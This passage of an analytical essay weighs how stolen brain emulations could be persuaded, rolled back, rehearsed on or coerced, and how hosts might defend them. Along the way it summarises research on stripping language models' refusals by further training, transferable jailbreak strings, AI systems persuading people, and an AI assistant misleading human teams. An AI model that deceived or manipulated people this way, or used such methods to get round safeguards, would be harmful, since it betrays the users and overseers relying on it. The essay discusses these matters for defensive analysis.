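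The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. A host might therefore weaken an AI recruiter by delaying and shortening messages from strangers, but the emulated person still wouldn't be safe, because the restricted system was as persuasive as the coached debaters.

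Changing someone's opinion is easier than getting them to act. In the same project, people who had talked to an AI system gave charity an average of 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while people who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that short conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so a recruiter would probably have more success with an emulated person who already wanted to leave than with a contented one.

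None of these figures measures how likely an emulated person is to betray someone. People give up almost nothing by signing a petition, and they would presumably resist much harder if they had to break a promise or risk their lives. But the participants talked to strangers for only a few minutes, while a recruiter like Kuo can spend months becoming a friend.

### Making one person's help insufficient

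The strongest defence is to limit what an attacker can gain by persuading the person. Multi-party authorisation does this by requiring several people to approve a sensitive act separately. Suppose making a new copy requires approval from the emulated person and two out of three outside custodians. If an attacker has a 20% chance of persuading the person and a 5% chance with each custodian, and these chances are independent, the chance of getting enough approvals is about 0.15%.

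That figure holds only if the custodians decide independently. In practice, the emulated person would be better than anyone else at persuading custodians to help the attacker, because some custodians would love and trust them. If the person's pleading raised each custodian's chance of giving in to 30%, the attacker would succeed about 4% of the time, roughly thirty times the earlier figure. At least one custodian should therefore be a professional with no personal tie to the emulation, and each custodian should investigate the request independently.

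A waiting period would also help, because persuasion fades. In the 2025 experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect on opinions remained after a month. In the contest with the debaters, the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A month's delay would remove more than half of an effect like the one in the 2025 experiment, if the attacker couldn't keep talking to the person during it. The delay wouldn't protect a secret that the person could give away in one sentence.

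For secrets like that, the host has to limit what the person knows, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend for AI researchers. An emulated person needs to know who their custodians are, what their contract allows and how to reach a lawyer, but not the address of the data centre, the backup schedule or which employee carries the drives. Too much secrecy would make them easier to fool, because they couldn't recognise a fake custodian without knowing how the real ones get in touch.

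### Passwords that people can't reveal

Another possible defense is to give the person a secret that they could use but couldn't reveal. In *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* (2012), Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues tried to do this for ordinary people, to protect guarded buildings from attackers who capture an employee and force them to give up a password.

The method uses implicit learning, the kind that lets people ride a bicycle without being able to explain how. Circles fall down six columns on a screen, and the player presses the matching key as each one reaches the bottom. For about 80% of the game, the circles follow a hidden sequence of 30 keys, chosen from about 248 billion possibilities. After 30 to 45 minutes, players do better on the hidden sequence without knowing what it is. In the first experiment, they hit 79.2% of the circles in their own sequence and 70.6% in unfamiliar ones.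 To log in, the player plays a mix of the trained sequence and two others for five or six minutes, and the computer checks whether they do better on the trained one.

Threats can't make a player reveal a sequence that the player doesn't consciously know. Testing the player on random sequences doesn't help much either. A year of non-stop testing would cover about 100,000 sequences, which gives a one in 2.5 million chance of finding the right one, and so much practice might wipe out the player's memory of it. In tests, players also didn't give the sequence away through its three-key fragments.

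The method wasn't yet reliable enough for real use. A later version of *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* reports that the test detected the trained sequence in 25 of 35 people immediately after training, and in 49 of 80 after two weeks. At the two-week rate, the test would reject almost four in ten legitimate users.

The system has a deeper problem with emulations, because it assumes that an attacker must play the game in person, in front of a guard who checks that no machine is helping. Bojinov and colleagues accept that it wouldn't work remotely, because an attacker could force the real user to log in and then take over the session. An emulation would always log in remotely. Anyone who could run a copy of it could make the copy play, since the copy would have the same skill.

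An attacker with a copy could also work out the sequence. Players show some learning on fragments of four or five keys, and there are only 750 possible four-key fragments. Testing a living captive on all of them many times might spoil the memory, but an attacker could restore the copy after each test. Someone who understood the emulation's synapses well enough might read the sequence from the file. The password would be safe while the attacker can only talk to the person, but a key that the host had never given the person would also be safe, and it is simpler.

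### Fair treatment

Disgruntlement was a motive for 20 of the 67 spies in Herbig's latest group. She defines it as feeling betrayed, disappointed or resentful, usually about treatment at work. An emulated person could have much better reasons to feel this way than an office worker, particularly under some of the restrictions recommended by frameworks for securing model weights. The evidence that better treatment would prevent betrayal is indirect, because spies may exaggerate a grievance to excuse what they did. But a host would have good reasons to treat the person fairly even if doing so didn't improve security.

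Fair treatment would also make an attacker's offers less attractive. Someone who can already move to another host has much less reason to accept a promise of freedom, and a friendly stranger has less influence over someone who talks to old friends every day. The host could also promise not to punish anyone who quickly admits a mistake. Extortion that starts with a small favour works only while the target is afraid to confess, so a believable promise would remove much of the attacker's leverage. These measures would not stop someone who sincerely believed in the attacker's cause.

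### The person as a guard

Unlike a weights file, a well-treated emulated person could notice an attack and would have a stake in stopping it, so they might also be the best guard the host had. Suppose someone claiming to be a new engineer asks the person to open a diagnostic file. A busy employee might agree to save time, since a theft would mainly hurt the company. For the emulated person, a theft could mean kidnapping, so they would have a strong reason to call a custodian first. They would also be there all day and would know their own visitors and routines better than the security staff did.

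How far the host could rely on an emulated person to resist theft would depend on how it treated them. The person would be acting in their own interest, so they would protect the host's property only while they expected a worse life with the thief. A person who preferred the thief's offer would stop resisting and might open the file on purpose.

The person also couldn't see most of what happened to them. They wouldn't notice if someone copied them during a pause or copied a backup stored elsewhere. A corrupt engineer could also hide a warning from them. The host could give the person a record of every copy, pause and restart, but someone outside the company would have to check it against the machines and tell the person privately whether it was accurate.

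Making a new copy could require the emulated person's approval as well as that of others. A thief who had bribed the staff and deceived the custodians would still have to fool the emulated person, who has the most to lose. Enforcing this would require hardware that blocks the release of a readable copy without the person's approval, and the host would have to make sure that no older copy was exempt from that rule.

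## What changes when an attacker can restart a mind and try again?

A person who turns down a bribe remembers it, so each failed attempt makes the next one harder. They will already be suspicious if the same stranger comes back with a better offer or another stranger tells a similar story, and they may have warned a colleague.

An attacker who holds a saved state of an emulation can run the emulation, try an approach and, if it fails, stop the emulation and reload the saved state. Returning a system to an earlier state is called rollback. The restarted person doesn't remember the failed approach and hasn't warned anyone about it, while the attacker remembers everything and can improve the approach each time.

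Ordinary computers have the same weakness. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian et al., 2025) gives the example of a program that blocks an account after ten password attempts and keeps the count on disk. An attacker who can crash the machine and restore an old copy of the disk also restores the old count, so they can keep guessing indefinitely. An emulated person's suspicion is a bit like that count, because restoring an earlier copy of their memory resets it.

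A host could use this method on a person in its own care. If the person refused to renew their agreement with the host, the host could restore a state saved before the refusal and ask again in different words, repeating this until the person agreed. The person would sincerely remember agreeing the first time they were asked.

AI companies already face the problem of unlimited retries to some extent, because a language model normally starts each new conversation from the same state. To compensate, the company logs requests, limits how many a customer can make and closes suspicious accounts. A thief who runs stolen weights avoids these controls and can query the model as often as they like. A thief who runs a stolen emulation also avoids the host's monitoring, and each restart erases the person's memory of the attack.

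### How far repetition gets

If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 95% chance in 300.

At the rental prices estimated earlier, 300 one-hour conversations with an emulation would cost between $6 million and $24 million. RAND puts the budget of a standard operation by a leading state agency at $10 million, so such an agency might be able to afford them. With a stolen language model, 300 hours of conversation would cost less than $10,000.

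The attempts would not really be independent, though. Suppose half of all people would never yield, whatever anyone said, and the other half have a 2% chance of yielding each time. A first attempt on a random person still has a 1% chance of success. After 300 attempts, nearly everyone in the second half has yielded, so the success rate levels off at 50%. The 50% is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the real figure or can measure it in living people, because they can't be restarted.

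The attempts would also resemble each other. A simulation that starts from the same state, with the same inputs and random numbers, does the same thing every time, so a failed conversation repeated word for word would fail again. The attacker has to change something, but 300 versions of a story about a charity won't help if the person never trusts charities.

An attacker who can restart an emulation can also save their progress. Suppose persuading it takes ten steps in a row, each with a 50% chance of success. A single conversation would succeed about 0.1% of the time, so an attacker who always restarted from the beginning would need about a thousand conversations on average. If they saved the emulation's state after every successful step and returned to it after every failure, they would need only about 20 tries at single steps. Human recruiters also work in small steps, but they can't undo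 a step that goes wrong.

A firm rule probably protects a person against repeated attempts better than good judgement does, because someone who considers every offer on its merits will eventually misjudge one. A person who decided before the scan never to approve a copy without speaking to a custodian might never yield, if they can keep to the rule even when the attacker's story is frightening.

### Extracting a secret with two harmless answers

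Restarting can also reveal a secret even when the target makes no mistake. One example is the Schnorr identification protocol, which Claus Schnorr published in 1989. It lets a prover convince a verifier that the prover holds a secret key without revealing the key. Real versions use enormous numbers, but small ones show how it works.

Everyone knows the numbers p = 23, q = 11 and g = 2. The protocol raises 2 to various powers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. These remainders repeat every 11 powers, so calculations with the powers themselves keep only the remainder after dividing by 11. The prover's secret is 7. The public key is 2<sup>7</sup> = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. An identification then takes three messages:

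1. The prover picks a random number, 5, and sends 2<sup>5</sup> = 32, which leaves 9.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, 3.
3. The prover multiplies the challenge by the secret and adds the random number. This gives 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, which leaves 4 after dividing by 11, so the prover sends 4.

The verifier checks that 2<sup>4</sup> and 9 × 13<sup>3</sup> leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 16, so the prover passes. The answer 4 doesn't reveal the secret, because for every possible secret, some random number would have produced a 4.

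Now suppose an attacker restores the prover to the moment just after it sent the 9. It still has the same random number, 5. This time the attacker sends the challenge 8, and the prover answers 5 + 8 × 7 = 61, which leaves 6. The attacker subtracts one answer from the other, which removes the random number, and divides by the difference between the challenges:

secret = (4 − 6) / (3 − 8) = 2/5 = 7 (modulo 11)

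Dividing by 5 here means finding the number that leaves 2 when multiplied by 5, and 5 × 7 = 35 does.

Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues (2001), in *Identification Protocols Secure against Reset Attacks*, point out that an attacker who can restart the prover can break every protocol in which the prover shows that it knows a secret. This is because cryptographers define a program as knowing a secret if someone who could restart it at will could extract the secret from it.

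The attack is useful when the attacker can run the saved state but can't read it, since otherwise they could simply look up the 7. Bellare and colleagues describe a thief who captures a smartcard with secure hardware. The thief can't see what is inside, but can disconnect the battery to return the card to its starting state, and then question it again. An emulation inside sealed chips would be in the same position as the card. An unencrypted one might be too, at least in part, because reading a particular memory from trillions of synapses could turn out to be much harder than running the emulation and asking. (This is an inference, since nobody has an emulation to try it on.)

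A similar attack would work on ordinary human secrets. Suppose a thief wants to know the lowest price at which an emulated person would sell their company. The thief offers each restarted copy one price and notes whether it accepts. If each offer halves the remaining range, 20 copies are enough to find the lowest price among a million possibilities. A person who heard all 20 offers would realise what was going on and stop answering honestly, but each copy hears only one.

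### Blocking a rollback

Cryptographers have found ways to protect keys against restarts. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Resettable zero-knowledge (extended abstract)*, Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000) showed that all known examples failed if an attacker could reset the prover and make it reuse its random numbers. They also constructed proofs that stay secure against such resets.

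Roughly, the verifier must first commit to its challenge in a sealed form that it can't change later. The prover then calculates its random number from that commitment with a secret function, so an attacker who goes back and commits to a different challenge makes the prover use a different random number. In the example above, the prover might use 5 for the challenge 3 and 9 for the challenge 8. Its answers would be 4 and 10, and the attacker's calculation would give 10, which is not the secret.

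These methods would protect a key held by the software around an emulation. They wouldn't protect the lowest price the person has in mind, because people can't calculate their reactions with a secret function. The methods also don't stop a thief from using a key without learning it. Bellare and colleagues note that an attacker in contact with the real prover can always pass the prover's messages on to the verifier.

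The other approach is to prevent the rollback itself with a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can only go up. Each time a program saves its state, it raises the counter, say from 41 to 42, and stores the 42 with the state. When the program restarts, it compares the stored number with the counter. If someone has restored the older state, which is marked 41, the numbers don't match and the program doesn't run.

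Existing counters are slow. According to *Trust Management as a Service* (2020), those on Intel's SGX platform can increment at most 20 times a second, and constant use considerably shortens their life. An emulation that saved its state every five minutes would need only about 105,000 increments a year, so speed would not be a problem, though wear might be.

Crashes are more serious. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) explains that a program can't tell a rollback from a crash. If the power fails after the counter goes up but before the new state is safely on disk, the latest usable state looks out of date. A strict counter would then prevent the person from being restarted, and an attacker who wanted to kill them could cause such a crash. Chu and colleagues avoid this by also sending the program's disk writes to backup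 machines, so that the program can recover after a rollback. This slowed most of the programs they tested by no more than 19%. For an emulation, these backups would also be more copies to guard.

A counter normally belongs to one protected program on one server, so an emulated person who moved to another server would need a way to bring the count. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes a system that moves the counter's value with the rest of the state and stops the program if the new machine doesn't load it correctly.

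Counters seem most useful against a host that wants to restore the person to an earlier state and ask the same question again. If the outside custodians kept the count, the host could not do this without the custodians knowing. The custodians could approve a rollback after a genuine crash and make sure the person learned how much time they had lost.

Counters don't protect a readable copy on a thief's own machines, because the comparison is an instruction in the program that the thief can delete. If the copy is still encrypted, and only genuine chips that check the counter can decrypt it, the thief has to defeat the chips first. Chu and colleagues assume that attackers can't do this, but the physical attacks on confidential computing described earlier show that attackers sometimes can.

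### Steering a brain with a model of it

An attacker with a copy of an emulated person could repeat conversations with it, and could also use it to search for words, images or sounds that have a particular effect on that person. Neuroscientists have done something similar with much cruder models of the brain.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, studied V4, a visual area that responds to shapes and textures, in macaque monkeys. They recorded how small groups of neurons there reacted to ordinary pictures and fitted an artificial neural network to predict the reactions. A computer then adjusted the pixels of a random image, step by step, to increase the predicted activity of one chosen group, and the researchers showed the monkeys the result.

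An earlier version, *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis* (2018), gives results for 62 recording sites in two monkeys. The images pushed 41 sites beyond the highest activity that any of 640 naturalistic pictures had produced. When the images also had to keep the other sites quiet, they succeeded for only 19. Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity* reports that target neurons were about 40% more active on average than with natural images. The model was nearly 90% accurate at predicting responses to natural images but only 54% for the artificial ones.

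Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, did something similar with sentences and people. They scanned five people's brains as they read 1,000 six-word sentences, then trained a model to predict how strongly the brain's language areas would respond to any sentence. They used the model to search about 1.8 million sentences and pick 250 that should produce a strong response and 250 that should produce a weak one. In three new people, the response was 85.7% higher to the first set than to ordinary sentences, and 97.5% lower to the second. In four more people, scanned with a different design, it was 12.9% higher and 56.6% lower.

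The sentences that produced strong responses were odd, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will," while those that produced weak responses were plain, such as "We were sitting on the couch." The language areas apparently work harder on surprising or badly formed sentences, and there is no sign that the sentences changed what readers believed or wanted. The model's predictions for single sentences were also fairly rough, correlating at 0.43 with the measured responses.

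Later work has tried to influence emotions. *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) generated images meant to raise or lower activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and tested them on six new people. The images meant to raise activity did so compared with neutral photographs, but those meant to lower it had no statistically significant effect. Neither kind did better than the best ordinary photographs, and the successful images mostly showed faces with strong expressions, which someone might have guessed would work. *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adjusted images in a loop using EEG, which records brain activity through the scalp. Many of its tests used a computer model in place of a brain, and its experiment on emotions relied on what people reported feeling, not on EEG.

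Activity in a brain region is a weak predictor of what someone will choose, and none of these studies got anyone to break a promise or hand over a secret. But an attacker with an emulation wouldn't need to know which brain activity leads to which decision. They could try an approach and see whether the copy agreed, without understanding why it worked. The experiments suggest that a search with an imperfect model can find stimuli with unusually strong effects on real brains, though they don't show that every person has some combination of words that would change their mind.

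### Rehearsing on a copy

Suppose a thief has a stolen copy but wants something only the original can provide, such as approval for a transfer. The thief could first practise on the copy, restarting it hundreds of times to learn which opening keeps it talking, which friend's name it trusts and which threat frightens it most. Then they could call the original, who would be hearing the rehearsed story for the first time.

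*Learning to Lie (2025)* describes a partial analogue. An AI assistant helped teams of people honestly for ten rounds of a task, then tried to mislead them for another fifteen, using a model of how the team would react to plan its attack. The model was based on psychological theory for twelve teams and learned from data for thirteen. Both groups scored below what their first ten rounds predicted, but the drop was statistically significant only for the teams facing the learned model. The more damaging attacker thus relied on a learned model of people's behaviour, and an emulation would be a far more detailed model of one particular person.

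Attackers can also rehearse on AI models. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used openly available language models to find strings of text that made the models answer harmful requests. Some of these strings also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen. A company's stolen weights would be an even better practice target, because they would match the model on the company's servers until the company changed that model.

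The original person would keep changing without anyone updating them, so a copy from three years ago wouldn't know about a new friend, a recent quarrel or a lesson learned from another attack. Long-standing fears and loyalties would probably still be useful to the thief. The best of 300 rehearsals would also have succeeded partly by luck. A conversation that worked on one saved state might fail if the original had slept badly or misheard a word. A careful thief would therefore test the script on copies in different moods and keep only what worked on most of them.

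If someone steals a copy, the host should tell the original at once, even if the theft is embarrassing. The original can then make changes that the copy can't predict, such as agreeing on new security questions with the custodians or refusing to discuss transfers with anyone who calls. The host could further reduce the risk by requiring other people's approval, since a copy is much less useful for rehearsing a conversation with a custodian than for rehearsing a conversation with the original.

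### Testing copies for loyalty

Defenders could restart copies too. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that this could produce emulations whose motives others could trust. Because copies from one saved state start with the same loyalties, an organisation could test some of them psychologically and in staged situations, examine their software directly, and then rely on the others. It could delete each working copy after a short time, before experience changed its loyalties, and start a fresh one.

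Shulman thought that economic competition would favour groups of copies willing to accept this. He called these groups superorganisms. Their members could staff a police force that never drifted from its original values, or joint teams that inspected countries for forbidden weapons. If the inspectors regularly returned to an earlier saved state, the inspected country would not have to worry about what they had learned there. He thought superorganisms might solve problems of global coordination, but warned that the same methods could support a permanent totalitarian government.

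As a security check, the method has the same limits as an attack by repetition. If 300 copies all resist a staged bribe, the host can be about 95% confident that the chance of yielding is below 1% per attempt. But that estimate applies only to approaches like the one it tested, and a real attacker might make thousands of attempts or think of something new. A copy that suspected a test might also behave better than usual. If some copies did yield, the host's notes would list what worked, which would be very valuable to a thief.

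Such tests would raise serious moral problems. A test of whether someone would give in to save their daughter works only if they believe she is in danger. The host would have to deceive and frighten a person hundreds of times, and then delete each copy, leave it paused or pay to keep it running. Shulman's proposals for making emulations more productive go further, since they would involve deleting enormous numbers of short-lived copies. He also expected that most experimental changes to the brain software would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill.

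Shulman thought some people would accept deletion. On some views of personal identity, deleting a copy after an hour is no worse than forgetting an hour, as long as another copy continues. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. But he notes that the question was about a person's future self, not about copies that exist side by side. A copy might also change its mind as its deletion approached, even if the original had agreed to it. Even if deletion were only forgetting, the copy would still have spent its last hour believing that its daughter might die.

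A host could instead test the running person occasionally, with their general consent and without making a copy, much as many companies test their staff with fake phishing emails. This would produce far fewer results, and the host would have to leave out the cruellest tests. But the person would remember each test and might recognise a similar trick later, whereas anything a copy learns is lost when it is deleted.

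## Would a stolen emulation's refusal stop the thief?

Someone who steals an AI model doesn't need its cooperation. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights can use the model without restrictions given only the network's architecture and the computing power to run it, which in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief with an emulation would need far more computing power, and the emulated person could refuse to cooperate. How well a refusal would protect that person depends on what the thief wants and whether the thief can change the person's mind by altering the emulated brain.

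### Why a model's refusals don't last

AI models refuse some requests too, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, because developers train them to. Companies also run separate filters on their servers that check what goes into a model and what comes out. A thief who copies only the weights doesn't get these filters. The trained refusals come with the weights, but more training can remove them.

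Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, so every user has what a thief would have. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this a lot of work. People have already trained thousands of open-weight language models to stop refusing. Even training on harmless text can accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

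O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether a model that had never learned dangerous facts would be harder to misuse than one trained to withhold them. They removed documents about risky areas of biology from the training text, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, consistently failed within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text from the risky areas, and they did no worse than an unfiltered model in other subjects.

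However, the filtered models could still answer the risky questions when the prompt contained the necessary information. None of the defences the team tested withstood further training combined with supplied information. The models were also small, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to build a weapon. Casper and colleagues report that another attempt at filtering, on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, was ineffective. They also conclude that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for general tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. So researchers can make a model's ignorance last, at least in some fields, but they don't know how to do the same for its refusals.

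A host can't filter out what a person learned before the scan, so a stolen emulation could protect that knowledge only by refusing to share it. In a language model, refusal is weaker protection than filtering. Refusal might last longer in an emulation, because the thief would have to pressure the emulation or alter its brain, and both are probably harder than retraining a model.

### Forcing a skilled person to work

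A stolen emulation of an engineer could refuse outright, or it could agree and then work slowly, pretend not to understand, or hide a design flaw that would show up only years later. But captors have often got skilled work out of prisoners.

From the 1920s to the 1950s, the Soviet secret police ran laboratories, known as sharashkas, where imprisoned scientists and engineers worked. Andrei Tupolev and his team designed the Tu-2, an important Soviet bomber of the Second World War, while they were prisoners. Lev Theremin built a listening device that hung inside a carved wooden seal in the American ambassador's Moscow residence for seven years. Both jobs required creativity, and a reluctant worker could easily have spoiled them.

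But the prisoners had reasons to do well that a stolen emulation might not have. Conditions in a sharashka were usually much better than in an ordinary camp, where many prisoners died. The geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky almost starved in a camp before the authorities moved him to Laboratory B, a nuclear research site run as a prison, where he headed a division. Success could also bring release, as it did for Tupolev in 1941, and many prisoners wanted their country to win the war. The surviving accounts probably favour the successes, because historians write more about famous designers. The sharashkas are good evidence that captives can do excellent work, but weaker evidence that threats alone would make them do it.

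Online-scam compounds in Southeast Asia provide more recent evidence, on a much larger scale. The UN human rights office's report *A Wicked Problem* (2026) cites estimates that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in these operations. Recruiters deceived most of them about the work or the conditions. An earlier UN release, published by Scoop as *Hundreds Of Thousands Trafficked To Work As Online Scammers In SE Asia*, describes many of the captives as well educated, computer-literate and multilingual. Their captors make them pose as investment advisers or lovers, which takes skill and improvisation.

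The managers rely heavily on violence. *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia's multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (Mishra, 2026) describes working days of up to 19 hours and morning assemblies where managers tortured members of low-performing teams in front of the others. One Thai captive had to bring in about $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to a harsher compound, according to the UN Human Rights Office's *UN report details grave abuses against those trafficked into scam centres* (2026). Most of the captives the office interviewed also received some pay, though never the full amount promised. The office interviewed only 19 survivors directly, so its findings can't show how many captives refused or deliberately worked badly.

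The method clearly makes money. OHCHR cites an estimate that the industry is worth more than $43.8 billion a year in the Mekong region alone. That is about $146,000 for each of 300,000 workers, though this figure is crude because the workforce estimate covers a wider area and includes managers and willing workers. Coercion works well here partly because a manager can count each captive's takings every evening, whereas sabotage in a bomber design or a piece of software is much harder to spot.

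A stolen emulation would have fewer ways out than these captives. Several thousand people left compounds on the border between Thailand and Myanmar in February 2025, after a crackdown. Others have died falling from roofs and balconies as they tried to escape. An emulation couldn't physically escape. If it became exhausted or broke down, the thief could restart it from a rested saved state, whereas a compound that works someone to death loses a worker. Families also look for missing relatives and sometimes pay for their release, but the family of a stolen copy might still have the original at home and not know that a copy was missing. The main difference in the emulation's favour is that it would cost more to run than a captive, whom a compound can feed for a few dollars a day.

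### Forcing a person to answer

The thief might want information instead of work. Torturing volunteers would be unethical, so the evidence on coercive interrogation comes from milder experiments and from real cases. In an experiment published in 2005, Melissa Russano and colleagues led some students to cheat on a task, then accused both the cheats and the innocent. Without special pressure, 46% of the cheats and 6% of the innocent students signed a confession. When the interrogator played down the offence and offered a deal, 87% of the cheats confessed, but so did 43% of the innocent.

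Harsh interrogation has produced serious errors. Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, a prisoner whom the United States sent to Egypt, told his interrogators there that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members to use chemical and biological weapons. The US government used this claim in its case for invading Iraq in 2003. Al-Libi later said he made it up to stop the mistreatment. In 2014, the US Senate Intelligence Committee reported that seven of 39 prisoners who underwent the CIA's harshest techniques gave no intelligence while in the agency's custody, and that others invented information. The CIA disputed the committee's conclusion that the techniques hadn't worked.

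Pressure therefore seems to produce more answers, but a larger share of them are false. How much the false answers hinder a thief depends on how easily the thief can check them. The thief can test a password in seconds and ask again if it is false, but may not discover a lie about what the person's employer plans to do next year until it is too late to matter. A refusal or a good lie would protect a secret that is hard to check much better than it would protect a password.

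Police often question suspects separately, because people who are lying tend to contradict each other. A thief could question several copies of one person in the same way, but agreement between the copies would mean much less. They would share the same memories and the same imagination, so they might well invent the same lie, and they would certainly share any honest mistake. Contradictions would be more useful to the thief, since copies would probably agree more closely on a real memory than on details they made up under pressure. (This is an inference, and it depends on how quickly copies diverge.)

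Some research suggests that kindness gets more information out of people than threats do. In a 2014 study, Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues interviewed 64 interrogators and detainees and found that detainees were far more likely to disclose information early when the interrogator built rapport. The results depend on what the participants remembered and chose to report, but they suggest that an emulated person who had prepared only to resist threats would be unprepared for the more effective approach.

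### Editing the refusal away

If neither threats nor kindness worked, a thief could try to alter the emulation until it agreed. This might be difficult at first, because researchers may be able to copy a brain long before they understand it. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argue in their roadmap for brain emulation that engineers would need to know how the brain's parts behave and connect, but not how a belief or a loyalty arises from them. In *The Age of Em*, an economist's forecast of a society of brain emulations, Hanson (2016) similarly assumes that people can't usefully reorganise an emulation's mind beyond a limited set of tweaks. If so, an early thief would have to deal with the person as they were, and a refusal would be a bigger obstacle.

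The strongest reason to doubt that a refusal would stop the thief is that AI developers change their models all the time without fully understanding them. In further training, an algorithm calculates, for every weight in the network, which small change would make the desired answer more likely, and then makes all those changes at once. In principle, a thief could apply the same procedure to an emulation's synapses without understanding them, with "yes" as the desired answer.

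Neuroscientists already do this with small models. In 2024, Michael Deistler and colleagues released Jaxley, software that applies this kind of training to detailed simulations of neurons, and used it on a network with 100,000 adjustable numbers. A human emulation would have about 170 trillion synapses, more than a billion times as many. The calculation would also have to follow each change through time, and a ten-minute conversation takes six million steps if each step is a tenth of a millisecond. A thief could shorten the conversation or train only part of the brain, but would not know what else the changes had damaged. A person's loyalty to a sister is probably tied to memories and habits that the thief needs intact. Retraining an emulation therefore looks possible but probably too difficult for the first thieves.

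Cruder changes would be easier, such as imitating a sedative by changing how every synapse of a certain type responds. Doctors and intelligence agencies tried something similar when they used barbiturates as "truth serums". The drugs made people talkative, but what they said was a mixture of fact and fantasy. In a Yale experiment published in 1951, some volunteers kept to an invented story even under the drug. An emulated drug might likewise weaken a person's resistance without making them accurate or useful. But the thief could try many doses on restarted copies, which no doctor could do with a living patient.

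Emulations might also be hard to edit only for a short time. In Asimov Press, Schons describes emulations as a tool for discovering how the brain computes. Researchers could record every neuron of an emulation at once and repeat an experiment from exactly the same starting point. Each discovery would help doctors treat illness, but it would also help anyone who wanted to change a stolen mind. A thief who couldn't edit an emulation at the time of the theft could store it until editing methods improved. A refusal that held in the first year might therefore fail twenty years later, even if the person's resolve hadn't weakened.

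### Would forced work pay?

Hanson expects ems to fear the theft of their minds, because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. But he argues that enslaving ems would bring little profit. Once enough people had been scanned, their copies would compete for jobs until wages fell close to the cost of the hardware. An owner who paid an em nothing would still pay for its hardware, so the owner would save only the small difference between the wage and that cost.

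Suppose the hardware costs $10 an hour and a willing em earns $11 for work worth that much. A slave owner saves $1 an hour, before paying for guards and supervisors. If the enslaved em's work is worth 10% less, it brings in $9.90 and the owner loses money. However, Hanson predicts only that wages will fall to within about four times the cost of hardware. If the willing em earns $40, the owner still profits unless forced work is worth at least 75% less. The argument also barely applies to the first emulations, because wages would still be high when few people had been scanned.

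Hanson's other argument is that force suits some jobs much better than others. In *The Future of Slavery*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he notes that slave owners used the threat of pain mainly for simple, easily supervised work, such as picking cotton. For complex jobs, which depend on attention and initiative and offer more chances for sabotage, they usually gave slaves more freedom and sometimes a share of the income. He expects most em jobs to be complex, so willing workers should generally do better than coerced ones. But he concedes that ems would be easier to monitor and keep from escaping, and that copies of a single enslaved em could fill every job for which slavery paid. A thief who stole several emulations would therefore need only one of them to give in.

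The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) argues that an owner could overcome an emulation's refusal to work. Employers can't easily tell whether a human worker is unable or unwilling to do a job, but Caplan thinks copying solves this problem. An owner could make a few dozen copies, offer them life or death depending on how well they did, and then threaten any later copy that didn't match their performance. The owner could also choose docile people to copy in the first place. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, replied that this would work only if the tasks were fairly uniform.

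Caplan's test also assumes that at least one copy does its best. All the copies would start with the same resolve, so if the person had decided before the theft to hold back, they might all set a low standard. Few people could keep that up under a threat of death, so the test would probably work on most people. It would work best for tasks with a measurable result, like those in the scam compounds, and worst for original research, where nobody knows in advance what a good worker could achieve. A thief would also have to take whichever emulations were badly guarded, and so couldn't choose docile people as freely as an employer could.

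A thief who only wanted skilled work would probably not steal an early emulation, because at the prices estimated earlier, running one would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, compared with $16 to $32 for a frontier AI model. The thief would have to want something that only the emulated person could provide, such as a secret, a relative's trust or a famous face.

### What a thief could afford

RAND gives each class of attacker a typical budget for a theft. If the attacker had the same amount again to spend on running what they stole, it would last this long:

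| Budget | Stolen AI model | Stolen emulation |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 13–26 days | 8–30 minutes |
| $1 million | 3.6–7 years | 13–50 hours |
| $10 million | 36–71 years | 5–21 days |
| $1 billion | 3,600–7,100 years | 1.4–5.7 years |

At these prices, a person could outlast most criminals simply by stalling, though not a state that was determined to continue.

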